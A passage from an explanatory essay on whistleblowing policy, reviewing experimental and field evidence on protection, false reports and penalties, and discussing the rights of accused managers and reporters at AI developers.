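| More productive employees who report when there was none | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigate | 93% | 65% |
| Violations that stay undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection produced more true reports and many more false ones. Based on the published rates, a report was about 3.7 times as likely when there was a violation as when there was none, but only about 1.5 times as likely with protection. Prosecutors investigated fewer reports, so more violations stayed hidden, and employers broke the rule no less often.

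The prosecutors' caution partly made sense. They gained 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one, so they gained on average only if the report was more than 20 / (10 + 20), or 67%, likely to be true. The share of reports that were true was 71% without protection and 58% with it.

But false reports don't fully explain the weaker deterrence. In another version of the experiment, protection applied only if the investigation confirmed the violation. False reports dropped to 19% among less productive employees and 5% among the others, while true ones stayed at 92% and 80%. Under this rule, 76% of reports were true, a higher share than without any protection, yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of reports. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider blamed fraudulent claims for the weaker deterrence in a 2017 version of their paper. In the 2020 version,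 they suggest that prosecutors may underrate reports once protection exists.

Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend protecting only the reporters who turn out to be right, because their game reveals the truth at once and real cases can take years. They cite a German geriatric nurse who truthfully reported her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights took her side. The employees in the game also knew for certain what the employer had done, whereas an engineer reading a test log can make an honest mistake.

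The 81% isn't a forecast for real workplaces either. Employees lost nothing by making a false report, and the instructions described reporting as asking for an investigation, so a false report may not have felt like lying. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false claims where people worry about their reputation and future jobs.

### Do lower costs bring more reports or worse ones?

Wallmeier and Promann (2025) ran a similar game with 147 students, but their authority acted on every report. When employees had both anonymity and protection from losing money, true reporting rose from 72% to 89% and false reporting from 13% to 54%. Embezzlement fell from 41% of rounds to 8%. With so little embezzlement left to report, only about one report in seven was true. A company that judged this system only by its substantiation rate would think it had failed, even though misconduct had fallen sharply.

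Managers also cooperated with the employee less often, in 17% of rounds compared with 34% when reports were anonymous but employees' money was not protected.

Most evidence from real workplaces comes from changes in unemployment benefits, which reduce the cost of losing a job. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when US benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints can't all have been baseless. An earlier version, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely protected whistleblowers from job loss would raise complaints by 36.9%.

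Dahl and Knepper studied a change in the opposite direction, when North Carolina cut its maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 and paid it for fewer weeks. The share of sexual harassment charges with merit then rose by 7 percentage points, an increase of more than 30%. They conclude that victims with less clear-cut cases had stopped reporting.

The two results are consistent. Suppose that 100 people file charges when losing a job is very costly, and 30 of the charges have merit. When the cost falls, 150 people file and 40 of the charges have merit. The share with merit drops from 30% to 27%, but the agency learns of ten more real cases. It also receives 40 more charges that fail, some of which name a person who did nothing illegal.

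Protection may also prevent harm. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found substantially fewer injuries after US states barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. The study attributes 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to these rules. Rewards are a different incentive, but they also seem to have brought in good cases. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that when court decisions raised the likely payment under the False Claims Act, people filed more lawsuits and the government joined a larger percentage of them.

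None of these studies covers AI developers. Regulators can check a missing guardrail against a written standard, but there is no such standard for which test results belong in a safety report, so more of the extra reports at AI developers might be honest disagreements.

### What an accusation costs an innocent person

In an experiment for *Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment*, Hersch and Viscusi (2026) asked a large, nationally representative US sample about job applicants whom an earlier employer had investigated. Many respondents opposed calling these applicants back even when the investigation had found no misconduct. Professional recruiters may judge differently, so the size of the effect in real hiring is uncertain.

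Hersch and Viscusi also note that companies can't guarantee confidentiality, because people talk and some future employers ask about past investigations. The risk is probably greater in AI, because few companies train the most capable models and their staff often know each other. A rumour that a manager hid a dangerous result could reach every likely employer.

An innocent manager can suffer before anyone has decided the case. The company may take away a project, hold back a promotion or stop inviting them to meetings. Even a well-run inquiry takes time. The median case in NAVEX's data took 28 days to close, up from 21 the year before.

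### Confidentiality and a chance to answer

Article 22 of the EU Whistleblower Directive gives the accused (the "person concerned") the presumption of innocence, the right to a fair trial and an effective remedy, and the rights of defence, including the right to be heard and to see their file. Authorities must protect the accused's identity during an investigation. Article 9 requires a company's own reporting channel to keep the identity of anyone mentioned in a report confidential. These rules apply to reports on subjects the directive covers, and national law fills in the details.

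Most private-sector employees in the United States have no general right to a hearing before they lose their jobs. If accused of wrongdoing, they depend largely on company policy, a contract or a later lawsuit for protection.

Hearing the accused is fair to them and improves the investigation. The manager may know that the team reran the test, or that a lawyer asked for the result to go into a separate document. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman without giving him a chance to respond, so they did not first find out which of the claims against him he could rebut. A powerful person who is told early may destroy records or pressure witnesses, but a company can copy the records and interview the others first, then hear the accused before it reaches any finding.

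The accused must know enough to reply, but that doesn't always include the reporter's name. The manager can answer the claim that a particular result is missing from a document without knowing who noticed. In a harassment case, the defence may depend on who is complaining, because the accused might show that they were somewhere else or that the complainant had a motive to lie. Article 16 of the directive allows an authority or a court to reveal a reporter's identity when the law requires it and it is necessary and proportionate, for example to protect the rights of the defence. In most such cases, the authority must tell the reporter first.

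A company also owes the accused a clear conclusion to the case. If the officer finds that the omission had a good reason, the company should say so in writing and tell everyone it interviewed.

### Do penalties for lying frighten honest reporters?

Article 23 of the directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information and to provide compensation for those they harm. It also requires penalties for employers who retaliate or reveal a reporter's identity. The directive does not penalise honest mistakes made on reasonable grounds.

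National rules can be stricter. Germany's whistleblower law makes people pay for damage caused by a false report if they were grossly negligent, even if they did not lie. An engineer who misread a log might worry that a court would call the mistake gross negligence.

Supporters of penalties for lying argue that a lie can end a career and that ignoring lies encourages more of them. They add that penalties help honest reporters by making their reports more believable. Opponents answer that the employer often decides what counts as a lie, even though the report may be about the employer's own conduct.

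In the stag hunt example, the engineer lost 8 by reporting alone and gained 2 if the report was supported, so the engineer needed an 80% chance of support. Suppose the company also imposes a penalty of 20 on anyone it believes lied.

- If the engineer sees a 5% chance that the company would mistake an honest lone report for a lie, the expected cost rises to 9. The required chance of support becomes 9/11, or 82%.
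- If the engineer puts that chance at 30%, the expected cost is 14 and the required chance is 88%.
- A liar with the same stakes and a 60% chance of exposure faces an expected cost of 20 and needs a 91% chance of support.

A penalty for lying therefore deters liars and has little effect on honest people, if the honest people trust the company to tell the difference. If they don't, it deters both groups almost equally. The laboratory and field studies above varied protection and pay but not the punishment for lying, so they can't show which situation is more common.

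An AI developer's staff have reasons for distrust, since proving a claim often requires records that the company controls. A narrow rule would reduce their fear of reporting. Before punishing a reporter, the company would have to prove that the reporter knew the claim was false, and its failure to confirm the report would not count as proof. Someone outside the accused person's chain of command would decide. Threatening language on the reporting form would probably do more harm than good, because honest first reporters read it when they are least sure of themselves. The accused can also sue for defamation, although defamation law usually protects honest internal reports.

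### Accusations in escrow

While an escrow holds the engineer's accusation against the manager, the manager can't answer it because nobody has told them about it. Ayres and Unkovic ask what duties, if any, the escrow agent owes the accused.

Defenders of secrecy can say that a report sealed in escrow does the manager no harm, because nobody investigates it and no future employer hears of it. Telling the manager would expose the engineer and defeat the escrow's purpose. The seal can also protect the accused from copied accusations, since other people can't see the original.

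The objection is that delay can destroy evidence that would clear an innocent person. In the earlier example of 100 lone reports, finding that a result was missing raised the probability of wrongdoing to 59%. Most innocent teams had written down their reason, and finding such a note would cut the probability to 2/14, or about 14%. If the deposit waits three years for a match and the company deletes old drafts after two, the note will be gone. Anyone could still see that the result is missing, so the probability would stay at 59% even for an innocent manager.

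EU data protection rules normally require an organisation that receives personal data about someone from a third party to tell that person within a month, unless doing so would seriously impair the purpose of holding the data. An escrow could probably rely on this exception, but it would still have to protect the person's interests in other ways.

The agent could protect the accused by deleting unmatched deposits after a fixed period and refusing to say whether anyone's name is on file. A developer could keep the drafts of every safety report for at least that long, so that the records survive without anyone having to know about a deposit. A match should open an investigation in which the accused can see the substance of both reports, but it should not count as a finding of wrongdoing.

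### When the reporter is accused in turn

Suppose that two weeks after the engineer's report, the manager complains that the engineer bullied a colleague. The complaint may be retaliation. It may also be true, and the colleague may have been too frightened to speak until then. Or the engineer may have expected the complaint and reported the missing result to gain protection, as many less productive employees did in the Hamburg game.

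The timing of a complaint against a reporter is useful evidence of retaliation, but it can't settle the matter. Suppose a genuine complaint is equally likely to arrive in any month of the year, while 75% of retaliatory ones arrive in the month after the report. A retaliatory complaint is then nine times as likely as a genuine one to arrive in that month. If 20% of all complaints about reporters are retaliatory, a complaint made in that month has a 69% chance of being retaliatory. That leaves a 31% chance that somebody was really bullied, which is too high to ignore.

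Employers argue, correctly, that a report can't give immunity for unrelated misconduct, or anyone facing dismissal would file one. Advocates for whistleblowers reply, also correctly, that a company can find something against almost anybody if it looks hard enough. If 30% of a developer's staff have sent a work file to a personal account in the past year, a search of the engineer's records has a 30% chance of finding a violation, whether or not the report was true. The company should therefore ask how it found the violation and what it did to others who had done the same. The public doesn't know the answer to either question in the case of Ryan Beiermeister, whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026.

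Two different investigators should handle the two complaints, and neither complaint should wait for the other. The log will show whether the result is missing, regardless of how the engineer treats colleagues. The engineer is now accused too, and has the same claim to confidentiality and a chance to respond. The colleague who complains of bullying needs protection from retaliation. If the company upholds the bullying complaint, it should base the penalty on earlier cases, and the manager should have no part in the decision.
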